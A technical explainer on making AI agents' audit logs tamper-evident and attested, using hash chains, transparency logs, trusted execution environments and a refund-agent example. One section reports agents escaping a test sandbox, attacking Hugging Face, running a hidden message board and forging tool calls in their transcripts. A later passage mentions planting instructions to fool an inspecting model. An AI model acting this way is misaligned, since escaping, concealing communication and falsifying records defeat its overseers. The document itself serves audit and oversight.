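# Trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs for AI agent audit records

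## What an agent's audit record must show, and what a software-only log can guarantee

An AI agent is a language model in a program loop that lets it call tools and act on outside systems. For example, it might read a message, query a database, send a payment, read the result and continue. The agent's operator, the company or person that runs it, normally keeps an audit record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls, policy checks and approvals. Auditors, customers, courts and regulators use these records to investigate problems or to confirm that none occurred.

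The operator's software usually writes an agent's audit record, and the operator stores the record and signs it, if anyone does. A reader therefore has to trust the operator, which may be the party with the most to lose from an accurate account. Two techniques are meant to reduce that trust. With hardware attestation, a processor produces signed evidence of which program wrote the record. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can convince a reader that a statement about the record, or about the model's computation, is true without revealing the data behind it. Both build on hashes, signatures, hash chains and public registers, which are older methods that need only software. The newer techniques are for guarantees that these older methods cannot provide.

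### One afternoon in a refund log

For example, a web shop might have an agent that answers customers and is allowed to refund up to 200 euros without human approval. One afternoon, the agent's log gains five entries.

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| e1 | A customer writes that a coat arrived torn and asks for the money back |
| e2 | The agent looks up the order, and the shop's database returns a price of 180 euros |
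| e3 | The policy check compares 180 euros with the limit of 200 and allows the refund |
| e4 | The agent refunds 180 euros through the shop's payment provider |
| e5 | The agent replies to the customer |

That same afternoon the agent also sent a refund of 950 euros. Nobody approved it, and the log has no entry for it.

A reader wants such a log to have integrity, completeness, fidelity, and attribution with time. Integrity means that entries have not changed since someone committed to them. A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing it, so that nobody can replace the data later. The log has integrity now, but would lose it if the shop's bookkeeper edited e4 next week to read 80 euros.

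Completeness means that the log contains every action it should. The refund log is incomplete because it omits the 950 euros, although all five of its entries are genuine and unaltered. A reader can confirm the integrity of each entry and still have no sign that a sixth action took place.

Fidelity means that an entry matches what really happened. Suppose the program wrote "allowed" into e3 without comparing anything, or the database returned a price of 120 euros and the program wrote 180 into e2. In either case the entry was false when it was written, even though nobody changed it afterwards and no entry is missing.

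Attribution with time records who produced an entry and when. The order of events matters because a policy check at 14:02 authorises a refund at 14:03, but a check at 14:05 is too late to authorise it. A reader may also want to know which agent produced e3, which model it ran on and which version of the refund policy applied.

How much protection the log needs depends on who might falsify it. An outsider may break into the shop's servers and delete the traces. The agent may falsify the log if it can write to its own log files or interfere with the program that records its tool calls. The operator can do so most easily because it holds both the storage and the signing key, and it may well want to hide an unapproved 950-euro transaction from its auditor. The machine's host is typically a cloud company, whose administrators can in principle read and change the memory and disks on which the shop's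 software runs. Ordinary log protection is designed to stop outsiders. A reader who distrusts the shop needs protection against the operator, which is much harder to get from software that the operator runs.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The hash of e4 therefore works as its fingerprint. The hash hides e4 only if e4 is hard to guess. Otherwise, a reader could hash "refund 1 euro", "refund 2 euros" and so on until one matched. A commitment that has to hide its contents therefore mixes in a random value.

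A signer computes a digital signature from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature on e4 shows that someone holding the shop's key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that the date in them is correct, because the signer can enter any date.

Five separately signed entries are still five loose sheets, and someone could remove one. A hash chain binds them. Starting from an agreed value `h_0`, the log program computes for each new entry

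`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

where `||` joins the two values end to end. So `h_5` depends on e5 and `h_4`, `h_4` depends on e4 and `h_3`, and a single value of 32 bytes fixes all five entries and their order.

Linking records by hash goes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) wanted a timestamping service that could not backdate a document even if it colluded with its customer. The service would link each certificate to the one before it by a hash. To insert a false date, it would have to forge a stretch of certificates that other customers already held.

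The choice of fields in `e_i` matters as much as the formula. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a software-only log in which each entry's hash covers exactly nine fields, including the timestamp, the action, its outcome and the previous entry's hash. The hash leaves out the fingerprint of the action's arguments, the approver's identity, the policy version, and the times of authorisation and completion. Microsoft warns that someone could change these five fields without invalidating the entry's hash, and plans to cover them in version 1.1. The separate fields for the policy decision and the matched rule, which are most of what e3 in the refund log is meant to record, are also missing from the list of nine.

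### Tampering with a signed chain

If the shop keeps its log as a hash chain and signs each new value `h_i`, a verifier, meaning whoever checks a record, can detect changes made by an outsider who lacks the signing key. Suppose an outsider changes e4 from 180 to 80 euros and leaves the rest alone. When the verifier recomputes the chain from `h_0`, `h_4` no longer matches the stored value, and neither does `h_5`, which depends on it. The outsider can recompute the hashes too, since H is public, but can't sign the new ones without the key.

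Truncation is harder to detect. If someone deletes e4 and e5 from a five-entry log, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain ending in `h_3`, which has a genuine signature from when it was the latest value. Nothing in the file shows that entries are missing. The verifier has to learn from another source that the log once had five entries, or that its last value was `h_5`.

A dishonest party with the signing key can rewrite the whole chain. For example, the shop could replace e4 with a refund of 80 euros, recompute `h_4` and `h_5`, and sign them again. No check on the file alone can distinguish the result from the original, because the shop built both in the same way.

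Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed a milder form of this problem in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). Their logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at noon finds only the noon key and cannot forge the morning's entries. The scheme protects only entries written before the takeover. A dishonest operator controls the machine from the start and can keep a copy of the first key, so the scheme gives a reader no protection against forgery by the operator.

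The shop can also keep two logs, giving its auditor the chain with the 180 euros and the tax office the one with 80. Both chains verify, so the two readers would notice the discrepancy only if they compared their values of `h_5`, which they have no particular reason to do.

The 950-euro refund needs none of these tricks. It never entered the chain, so there is nothing to alter or cut off.

### What an outside receipt exposes

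The shop has less freedom to alter the log once it sends `h_5` to an outside party. It usually sends it to a transparency log, an append-only register that is public or run by a third party and issues receipts for what it has recorded.

Such a register takes entries from many customers and has to prove that it contains one entry without sending all the others. Ralph Merkle's hash tree, invented in the late 1970s, keeps this proof small. The register hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. If it holds 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, it can prove that `h_5` is among them by sending the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. The verifier hashes the registered value, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. After 20 steps, the result should match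 the published root. The proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a plain chain of the same length, the verifier might have to process about a million entries.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, 2009) applied such trees to logs whose keeper is not trusted. Besides proving that an entry is in the log, their design can prove that today's tree begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged. Both proofs grow only logarithmically with the number of entries. Crosby and Wallach also recognized that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody asks for the proofs. Certificate Transparency, a set of public registers for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, has used the same design since 2013.

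Suppose the shop registers `h_5` at 15:00 and gets a signed receipt. If it later changes e4, the chain will no longer match the registered value, even if the shop recomputes and re-signs everything. The receipt also shows, without relying on the shop's word, that the five entries existed by 15:00. It doesn't show when they were first written, and the shop could have written anything before registering them. A shop that registers its log once a night can therefore change the day's entries until then without being detected.

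To detect truncation, the reader has to ask the register for the latest value under the log's name. If the shop registers every new value, `h_3` has its own valid receipt, so a reader who gets only the first three entries and that receipt sees nothing wrong.

Registration alone also doesn't stop the shop from keeping two versions of the log. The shop can register both, so that the auditor and the tax office each hold a genuine receipt. The duplication is exposed if one of them looks up everything registered for that log, or if the register refuses a new value that does not extend the old one. A dishonest register could show different trees to different readers. The standard defence is to have independent witnesses compare the roots they see and countersign them.

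None of the receipts reveal the missing 950 euros. The payment provider's statement would, because the shop does not control the provider's record. But that check compares two records and does not involve a hash.

### A proposed common format

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format that different vendors' agents could share for recording what they do. It is an Internet-Draft, a non-binding working document that expires after six months, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Birkholz and colleagues issued the first version in February 2026 and the next on 31 August. The IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists a few other proposals that already refer to it, including an architecture for auditing delegation between agents.

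The format has five entry types. A message entry holds what the user or the agent wrote. A tool-call entry holds a tool's name and arguments, and a tool-result entry holds what the tool returned. A reasoning entry holds the model's chain of thought where the provider exposes it; some providers encrypt it, so an auditor depends on their cooperation. An event entry records system events such as the start of a session or a change of permissions. If the policy check counts as a system event, the shop's five lines would become seven entries, because the lookup and the refund each split into a call and a result that share an identifier. A signed envelope contains all the entries and has room for receipts from a transparency log.

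The first of the draft's seven goals is to assure a reader that the recording matches the conversation that occurred. Birkholz and colleagues claim much less in their security considerations. They write that a valid signature identifies the signer but "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents". Nobody can detect changes made before signing, which happens only at the end of a conversation or at set checkpoints. Readers must trust the signer for the timestamps. A signer can also disown a record by claiming that somebody stole the key, so Birkholz and colleagues recommend an outside register. They also acknowledge that an agent "that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries".

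The refund log without its 950 euros still meets those rules. The shop can put it into the format, sign it and register it, and every check will pass. The draft has a field that names the recording program separately from the agent, which helps a reader judge how far to trust the recording. But the content of that field is also only the signer's claim. Hardware attestation is meant to provide firmer evidence of which program actually ran.

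Entries can also disappear without anyone cheating. Microsoft's specification requires the capture of every governance-relevant event, but it also requires that logging never delay the agent's decisions. When these requirements conflict, the second takes priority. Events wait for export in a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and when the queue is full, the program discards the oldest. After five failed exports in a row, it stops trying for 60 seconds. The program must count the events it discards, so a careful reader may at least learn that some are missing. This design is reasonable for a chat assistant, but for an agent that moves money, it is safer to hold the refund until the log has confirmed the entry, even though a broken log would then stop the shop's refunds.

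Customers' messages, tool results and reasoning may all contain personal data. Data-protection rules may require the shop to delete this data, while audit rules require it to keep its logs. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a company could keep cryptographic commitments to the content after deleting it. A commitment alone is of little use to a reader who wants to know whether all refunds stayed under 200 euros. Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem.

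### What the EU's AI Act asks of logs

The best-known legal duty to keep such records is in the EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The recorded events must help identify risky situations, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. The requirements are more specific for remote biometric identification, where logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

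Neither article requires tamper evidence. Neither mentions a hash, a signature or an outside register, and a plain text file that the provider can edit at will could satisfy the wording of both. The IETF draft is a little misleading on this point. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and write that all of them require some protection of logs against unauthorised modification, but they cite explicit requirements in only four: the payment-card standard PCI DSS, the US government's cloud programme FedRAMP, the audit criteria SOC 2 and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act is not among them, although a later table in the draft pairs the signed envelope with Article 19.

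The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. A refund agent probably belongs to neither group. The shop would face more pressure from its own auditors and, if the agent's systems handle card data, from PCI DSS.

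### Outside investigators with a company's records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. That analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes its evidence in detail, and so shows what a reader can do with records that the operator has written and selected.

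OpenAI supplied the investigators' two main sources. One was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the models' reasoning. The other was a dump of about 1.2 million entries from a software-package cache that the agents had turned into a secret message board. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and OpenAI repeatedly gave them more data on request. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but METR states that it redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.

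The investigators relied on OpenAI's statement that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they noticed nothing that contradicted it. They could be less certain that the message board was intact, because by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on the systems that ran the cache, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the board but cannot rule it out.

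The investigators could check completeness better, because they could compare the message board with the agents' transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators objected to the gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and delivered 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. It estimates that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts had gaps, mostly small and some caused by resets of the agents' containers, so the share of activity METR could see was a bit over 90%. This was a real check, though both records came from OpenAI.

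The agents themselves interfered with the record's fidelity. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts contain such forged tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the forgeries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR says it may have missed subtler ones, which would be designed to be harder to detect.

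The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed these times and tested their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved for them.

METR praises OpenAI's openness, and none of this suggests that OpenAI withheld anything. But a commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and demanded the kind of access that the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, has. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's list of what a thorough inquiry needs includes running the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

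If OpenAI had sent a hash of each transcript to an outside register during the run, the investigators could have checked for later edits themselves instead of relying on the company's assurance. The 96 transcripts with forged tool calls would also have passed this check.

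## How a processor vouches for the program that writes the record

Hardware attestation is meant to stop the shop from signing any log it likes. The log program runs in a part of the machine that the shop's administrators cannot access, and the platform signs a statement of which program is running there. The auditor then has to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program, but no longer has to rely on the shop's claim about which program produced the log.

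### Isolation from the machine's own administrator

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area that the processor isolates, meant to protect code and data even from the machine's administrator. On an ordinary cloud server, the administrator uses the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. The hypervisor can read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory, so whoever controls it could alter e4 before the log program hashes it.

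Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide TEEs called confidential virtual machines. Each includes a whole operating system, so the shop could move its existing log program into one with few changes. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), explains how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's data on its way to memory, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. The hardware also detects swapped, moved and replayed pages, because the hypervisor could otherwise undo a log entry by putting back an old encrypted page. The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off, so the shop's administrator could stop the log but could not quietly edit it in memory.

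AMD designed this for customers who trust their own program but distrust the cloud company. The auditor has a different worry, because the customer here is the shop, which wrote or chose the log program. Isolation stops the shop from interfering with the program while it runs, but doesn't stop it from loading a dishonest one. The design also assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the chip or its memory. A shop could do that to a server on its own premises, so an auditor should prefer one in somebody else's data centre.

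### Attesting the refund log

Remote attestation lets a distant verifier check which program an enclave holds. Suppose the auditor wants evidence about the shop's five entries, whose hash chain ends in `h_5`.

The procedure begins when the enclave starts. The hardware computes a measurement, which is the hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. AMD's security processor does this one page of memory at a time:

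`m_i = SHA-384(m_{i-1}, SHA-384(page_i), address_i, type_i, permissions_i)`

This is another hash chain, built the same way as the refund log. The last value, m, is 48 bytes long. It changes if any byte of a measured page changes, or if the same pages load in a different order or at different addresses.

The auditor then sends a fresh random value n, known as a nonce. The log program computes

`d = SHA-256(n || h_5)`

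and asks the platform for an attestation report that contains d. Both AMD and Intel reserve 64 bytes of the report for a value that the program chooses, and d takes up 32 of them. The platform puts m, d and its firmware versions into the report and signs it with its attestation key, a secret key that the hardware vendor or cloud provider has certified. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

The auditor first checks the certificates behind the report. On an AMD machine, an intermediate AMD key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to consult AMD's list of revoked certificates and to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because a network attacker could substitute a false one. A valid chain of certificates shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip and not from software imitating one.

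The auditor next checks the firmware version. AMD derives the chip's key from secrets fused into the silicon and from the firmware versions, so the same chip signs with a different key after an update. The auditor can therefore refuse reports from versions with known flaws. The auditor must also check that debugging was off and that m matches the measurement of the log program the shop is supposed to run. If m doesn't match, a different program is running. Finally, the auditor hashes n and `h_5` and compares the result with d. The values would differ if the shop had sent last month's report or a report about another log.

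Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this kind of binding on an agent's action record. He used a software simulation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements of what a computer loads as it starts. The nonce and the hash of the record's outcome went into the TPM's signed statement, and one register held a stand-in for the model's measurement. Sokolov's checker accepted a valid, fresh statement and detected a change to the model's value. It rejected an old statement replayed against a new nonce and a forged outcome presented with a valid statement.

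These results are expected from the cryptography. Sokolov says that an emulated chip cannot demonstrate hardware security, and both the record and the model's measurement were artificial. But his experiment shows that standard TPM tools are enough to build the binding.

The log program doesn't need to request a report for every entry. It can generate a signing key pair inside the enclave and put a hash of the public key in the report, along with a nonce. Asad and colleagues describe this pattern for encrypted web connections, but it works equally well for logs. The program then signs each entry with the private key. If it never releases that key, the shop cannot rewrite e4 and sign the chain again.

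### Who checks the report, and how fresh it is

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the IETF's general architecture for this procedure. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the refund case, the attester is the confidential virtual machine containing the log program, and the relying party is the auditor, who has to decide whether to accept the log. The verifier could be software on the auditor's own computer or an outside service.

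An outside service can receive the report in two ways. In the "passport model", the shop sends its report to the service, gets back a signed result and shows it to the auditor, the tax office and anyone else who asks. In the "background-check model", the shop gives the report to the auditor, who forwards it to the service. The passport model is convenient for a shop with many readers, but the shop can keep an old result and present it later. An auditor who distrusts the shop is better off using the background-check model with their own nonce.

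The verifier also needs reference values, the measurements it should expect. If these come from the shop alone, a match shows only that the shop runs the program it said it would run, which nobody else may have examined. The reference values must also be up to date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on their freshness. If the auditor's list still includes a version with a known bug, the shop can keep running that version and still pass the check.

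A nonce dates a report only roughly. If the auditor sends n at 15:00, a report containing it must have been made after 15:00. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that a program may have produced the values in a report long before they were signed, so the nonce doesn't show that the policy check in e3 happened at 14:02. The enclave's own timestamps may not help either, because many TEEs have no clock of their own and rely on one the host controls, although AMD's newest processors include a protected clock.

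RFC 9334 also allows for epoch identifiers, values that a trusted distributor sends to everyone involved at intervals. Suppose the distributor issues an unpredictable new value every minute, and the log program copies the latest one into each entry. An entry with the 14:02 value cannot have been written before 14:02. If the program also registers the entry with a transparency log and gets a receipt at 14:04, the auditor knows that the program wrote the entry between 14:02 and 14:04, whatever the host's clock showed.

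### What Intel, AMD and AWS measure and sign

The platforms differ in how much the launch measurement covers, and in whose signature the auditor ends up trusting.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own |
| Measured at launch | The initial contents, chiefly the firmware | The initial memory, which can include the operating system's kernel | The image file from which the enclave starts |
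| What signs the report | An Intel enclave on the same machine | The security processor on the chip | AWS's attestation service |
| Where the certificates end | Intel | AMD | AWS |

An Intel quote contains one launch measurement and four run-time registers. As *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) explains, the launch measurement covers the firmware and never changes during the virtual machine's life. The registers start at zero, and software can only add to them:

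`R_new = SHA-384(R_old || data)`

During boot, each layer measures the next before starting it, and the measurements of the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up settings go into one of these registers. An auditor who compares only the launch measurement has therefore checked only the firmware, and could accept a virtual machine running any log program.

On Intel processors, signing takes two stages. The virtual machine first obtains an unsigned report from the TDX module, Intel's software for managing these virtual machines. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, a separate "quoting enclave" on the same machine checks the report's authentication code. It then signs the report with its attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that key to Intel. The auditor also needs Intel's current data on firmware versions, the quoting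 enclave's identity and the lists of revoked certificates, as Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* specifies.

AMD's launch measurement, m, can cover more if the host passes the kernel directly to the virtual machine. It then includes the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's settings. If the log program is in that initial file system, m covers it too. Asad and colleagues warn that m leaves out whatever loads after boot, such as a disk the virtual machine mounts or code it downloads.

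In Nitro Enclaves, a hypervisor that AWS built and runs separates the enclave from the rest of the customer's machine. The enclave's attestation document also contains a measurement and data that the program chose, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that the certificates lead to AWS. AWS therefore hosts the machine, isolates the program and signs the evidence. This may satisfy an auditor who suspects only the shop, but it would be a poor choice if the auditor also suspects AWS.

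Whichever platform the shop uses, the auditor depends on a trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For TDX, Intel lists the processor, the TDX module, some signed start-up code and the quoting enclave. The auditor also has to trust the operating system inside the virtual machine, because a bug there could give an attacker control of the log program without breaking any of Intel's protections.

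### Tying the GPU's report to the CPU's

A large language model usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. If the shop hosts the model itself and wants the attestation to cover it, the auditor needs evidence about the CPU and the GPUs, and evidence that they belong to the same machine. Otherwise, the shop could pair a genuine report about its own CPU with a genuine report about a GPU somewhere else.

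RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device, in which one part collects and passes on the evidence of all the others. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) shows how Manifold Labs, which rents out computing power on other people's servers, does this with Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Software in the virtual machine first uses NVIDIA's tools to obtain a signed report that the attached GPUs are genuine and run in confidential mode, with encrypted memory. It embeds this report, with details of the machine, in the user-data field of the Intel quote, presumably as a hash, since the field holds only 64 bytes. Intel's signature therefore also covers the GPU evidence. A verifier repeats the exchange with a new nonce about every 72 minutes.

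The link is only as reliable as the software on the CPU side, because Intel's quoting enclave signs whatever 64 bytes the software supplies. The auditor must first establish from the measurements that this software collects its evidence from the attached GPUs. The GPU's report also doesn't identify the model. To identify it, the software has to hash the model's files and add the hash to the measurements, and Sokolov observes that not every deployment does this.

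Many shops would instead send each request to a company that runs the model. The shop's report could then cover the program that sent the request and recorded the answer, but not the model company's machines.

### From a valid report to a trustworthy record

A valid report doesn't by itself make the refund log trustworthy. The auditor needs an argument with four premises:

1. The attestation key signs only true reports.
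2. The measured code is the code that ran.
3. That code logs every action passing through it.
4. The program bound this log to the report.

If all four are true, the log contains every action that passed through the program, as the program observed it. The refund agent example shows how each could be false.

If someone extracts the attestation key from a chip, the shop could write its log on an ordinary laptop and attach a report with any measurement it likes. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have already done the equivalent on one generation of AMD processors. The auditor's other checks would not catch the forgery, because they all rely on the signature.

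The code that ran can differ from the measured code even when the hardware works correctly. For example, the shop could start an honest log program and then have it load a refund policy with a 1,000-euro limit from disk. The policy check would allow the 950-euro refund, and m would not change.

The premise about logging depends on what the program does, and the shop may have written it to skip refunds above 900 euros. The report would be genuine and the measurement would match, but the 950-euro refund would be missing from the record. Even a program without such a rule can log only what passes through it. If the agent or an employee can reach the payment provider from another machine, a refund made that way won't be logged. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping the provider's access key only inside the enclave, so that the agent has no other way to pay. The auditor would still have to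 ask the provider whether it has issued other keys.

Including `h_5` in the report prevents the shop from attaching genuine evidence to an invented log. But the shop could still start two copies of the same virtual machine, each with the measurement m and its own log, and show the auditor the copy that never handled the 950 euros. It could also restart the log program from a saved disk that predates an awkward entry. Every report would be true in both cases. To prevent them, the log program would have to register each new value with an outside transparency log and continue only from the latest registered value.

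### What can change after launch

A TEE's hardware keeps outsiders from changing a program's memory, but the program's inputs can still compromise it. Suppose the log program has a bug in the code that reads customers' messages. A customer could then write a message that takes over the program, and the measurement would stay the same because it describes the program as it was at launch. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, therefore overstates the protection when it says that a TEE "guarantees both code integrity and data confidentiality during execution".

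The shop can extend the measurements to material that loads later. The Linux feature dm-verity checks each block of a disk against a single hash for the whole disk. If the launch measurement covers that hash, it indirectly covers every file on the disk. On an Intel machine, the log program could also add the refund policy's hash to a run-time register before using the policy. If the shop later switched to a policy with a limit of 1,000 euros, the program would add the new policy's hash too, and nobody could remove either hash. This depends on the program recording each policy when it loads it. An attacker who controlled the program could load the new policy without recording it, but couldn't erase the hashes already in the register.

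Repeated attestation would not detect an attack that changes only the program's memory, because each new quote contains the same launch measurement and registers as before. A new round shows only that the machine is still running in confidential mode and that nobody has swapped the virtual machine for another. This limit applies to the 72-minute rounds that Patidar and colleagues say give the network real-time awareness of each machine's security.

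Some researchers want to attest behaviour as well as code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) traces this idea through two decades of work on computer security and applies it to AI agents on shared computing clusters. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether the actions it observes an agent taking stay within limits derived from the authorised job. For the shop, such a system might attest that no refund exceeded 200 euros without approval, which is much closer to what the auditor wants to know than a hash is. But the auditor would then need to know that the monitor reports accurately and sees every refund. The monitor's code would need attesting for the same reasons as the log program's.

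### What a matching hash leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program works properly. A log program that skips refunds above 900 euros has a measurement as valid as any other. The auditor learns something from m only if someone trustworthy has read the source code and confirmed that it produces m.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for services that forward requests to language models, describes how a client can check a program's measurement. The operator publishes the source code of each release and enters its measurement in a public transparency log. The client, or a coding agent acting for it, reads the source and builds the program. The client accepts the measurement only if it matches that build and appears in the log. An operator running a special version for one customer would have to publish that version too. The paper acknowledges that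 this relies on review, not proof, so a malicious author could still include harmful code that reviewers miss.

The build also has to produce identical bytes on every machine. A timestamp in a file or an unspecified library version is enough to change m. Each update also changes m, so an auditor who reviews a year of refunds may need a list of dozens of approved measurements.

AMD offers an alternative to the long list. The owner of a virtual machine can sign the expected measurement in advance with its own key, and the chip refuses to start anything else. The attestation report includes a hash of the owner's key, so verifiers can approve the key once instead of approving every version. This suits a company that checks its own machines. It would be useless to the auditor if the shop held the key, because the shop could approve any program. An outside reviewer would have to hold the key and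 sign each version after reading it.

### Code that the shop will not show

The shop may refuse to publish its code, for instance because customers could learn from it how to evade the fraud checks. The auditor then can't tell from a matching hash what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, describes a proposal that uses a second enclave. A language model in that enclave checks the secret code for backdoors, known vulnerabilities and unsafe dependencies, and rates it. The enclave's attestation report binds the rating to the hash of the code the model read, and the code never leaves the enclave.

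For the refund agent, the auditor would receive two reports. The inspector's report would contain the inspector's own measurement, which anyone can check because the inspector's code is public, and a hash that covers both the rating and m. The log program's report would contain m and the hash of n and `h_5`. Since m appears in both, the auditor can conclude that the rating applies to the program that wrote the log.

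In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built an inspector of this general kind. An outside party may ask it a limited number of questions about someone's private files, and it may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. The owner first commits to a hash of all the files. Every request the inspector makes and everything it receives then extend a hash chain that both sides sign.

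Rowstron tested the inspector on the published code of 21 computer-science papers and reports that it could tell the right code from deliberately mismatched code. It is much harder to find a single line that skips large refunds when the code's author wants to hide it.

An author could also plant an instruction in a file that tells the inspecting model to ignore errors. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this, since the inspector has to read the files. The hash chain at least locks in a record of what the inspector read, so the trick could be discovered later. But the owner keeps the full transcript, and the auditor would see it only if the owner agreed or a court ordered its release.

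The owner has even more influence in the prototype, which can send parts of the code to a commercial language model. The owner supplies the access key and so chooses the model used to check its code, and the model's provider sees whatever the inspector sends. A small model inside the enclave would avoid both problems, but would probably miss more.

Rowstron's hash covers a collection of files, whereas a processor measures the finished program in memory, so a shop could submit clean source code for inspection and run something else. To prevent this, the inspector would have to build the program from the inspected source, calculate the measurement the processor should report, and include it with the verdict.

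Allen and colleagues say that such audits solve the problem of secret code. It's too early to say that, because they also list as an open question how reliable the audits are against code written to pass them.

A shop can avoid much of the difficulty by splitting its software into two programs. The one that forwards tool calls and writes the log can be small and public, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* argues that a single user can review such code. The simple rule about 200 euros can go into the public program too. The fraud checks can stay secret in the other program, and the public one would record only their verdicts. The auditor could then confirm that a fraud check approved the coat refund before the payment went out, but could not tell whether the check was sensible.

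## Agent records written inside enclaves: systems, results and costs

Several groups have built or specified systems that attest what an AI agent or model did. Depending on the system, one attested record may cover a single reply, the result of a safety test, one decision, or a series of tool calls like those in the refund log.

### A public guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by Xisen Jin and colleagues, tests a design meant to expose developers who advertise a guardrail but don't run it. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages, tool calls or replies and can block them. The design is much like the split between a small public program and secret fraud checks.

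The enclave first loads a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the platform measures it. Only then does the developer load the private agent. The measurement therefore covers the wrapper but not the agent, and anyone can compute the expected value from the public source code. When a user sends a message x, the wrapper passes it to the agent, applies the guardrail and returns a reply r. It also requests an attestation report that contains

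`d = H(x, r)`

The user checks the report's signature and measurement, then hashes the message and reply and compares the result with d. If the shop used the 200-euro rule as its guardrail, the customer with the torn coat could confirm that a program with this rule produced the reply in e5.

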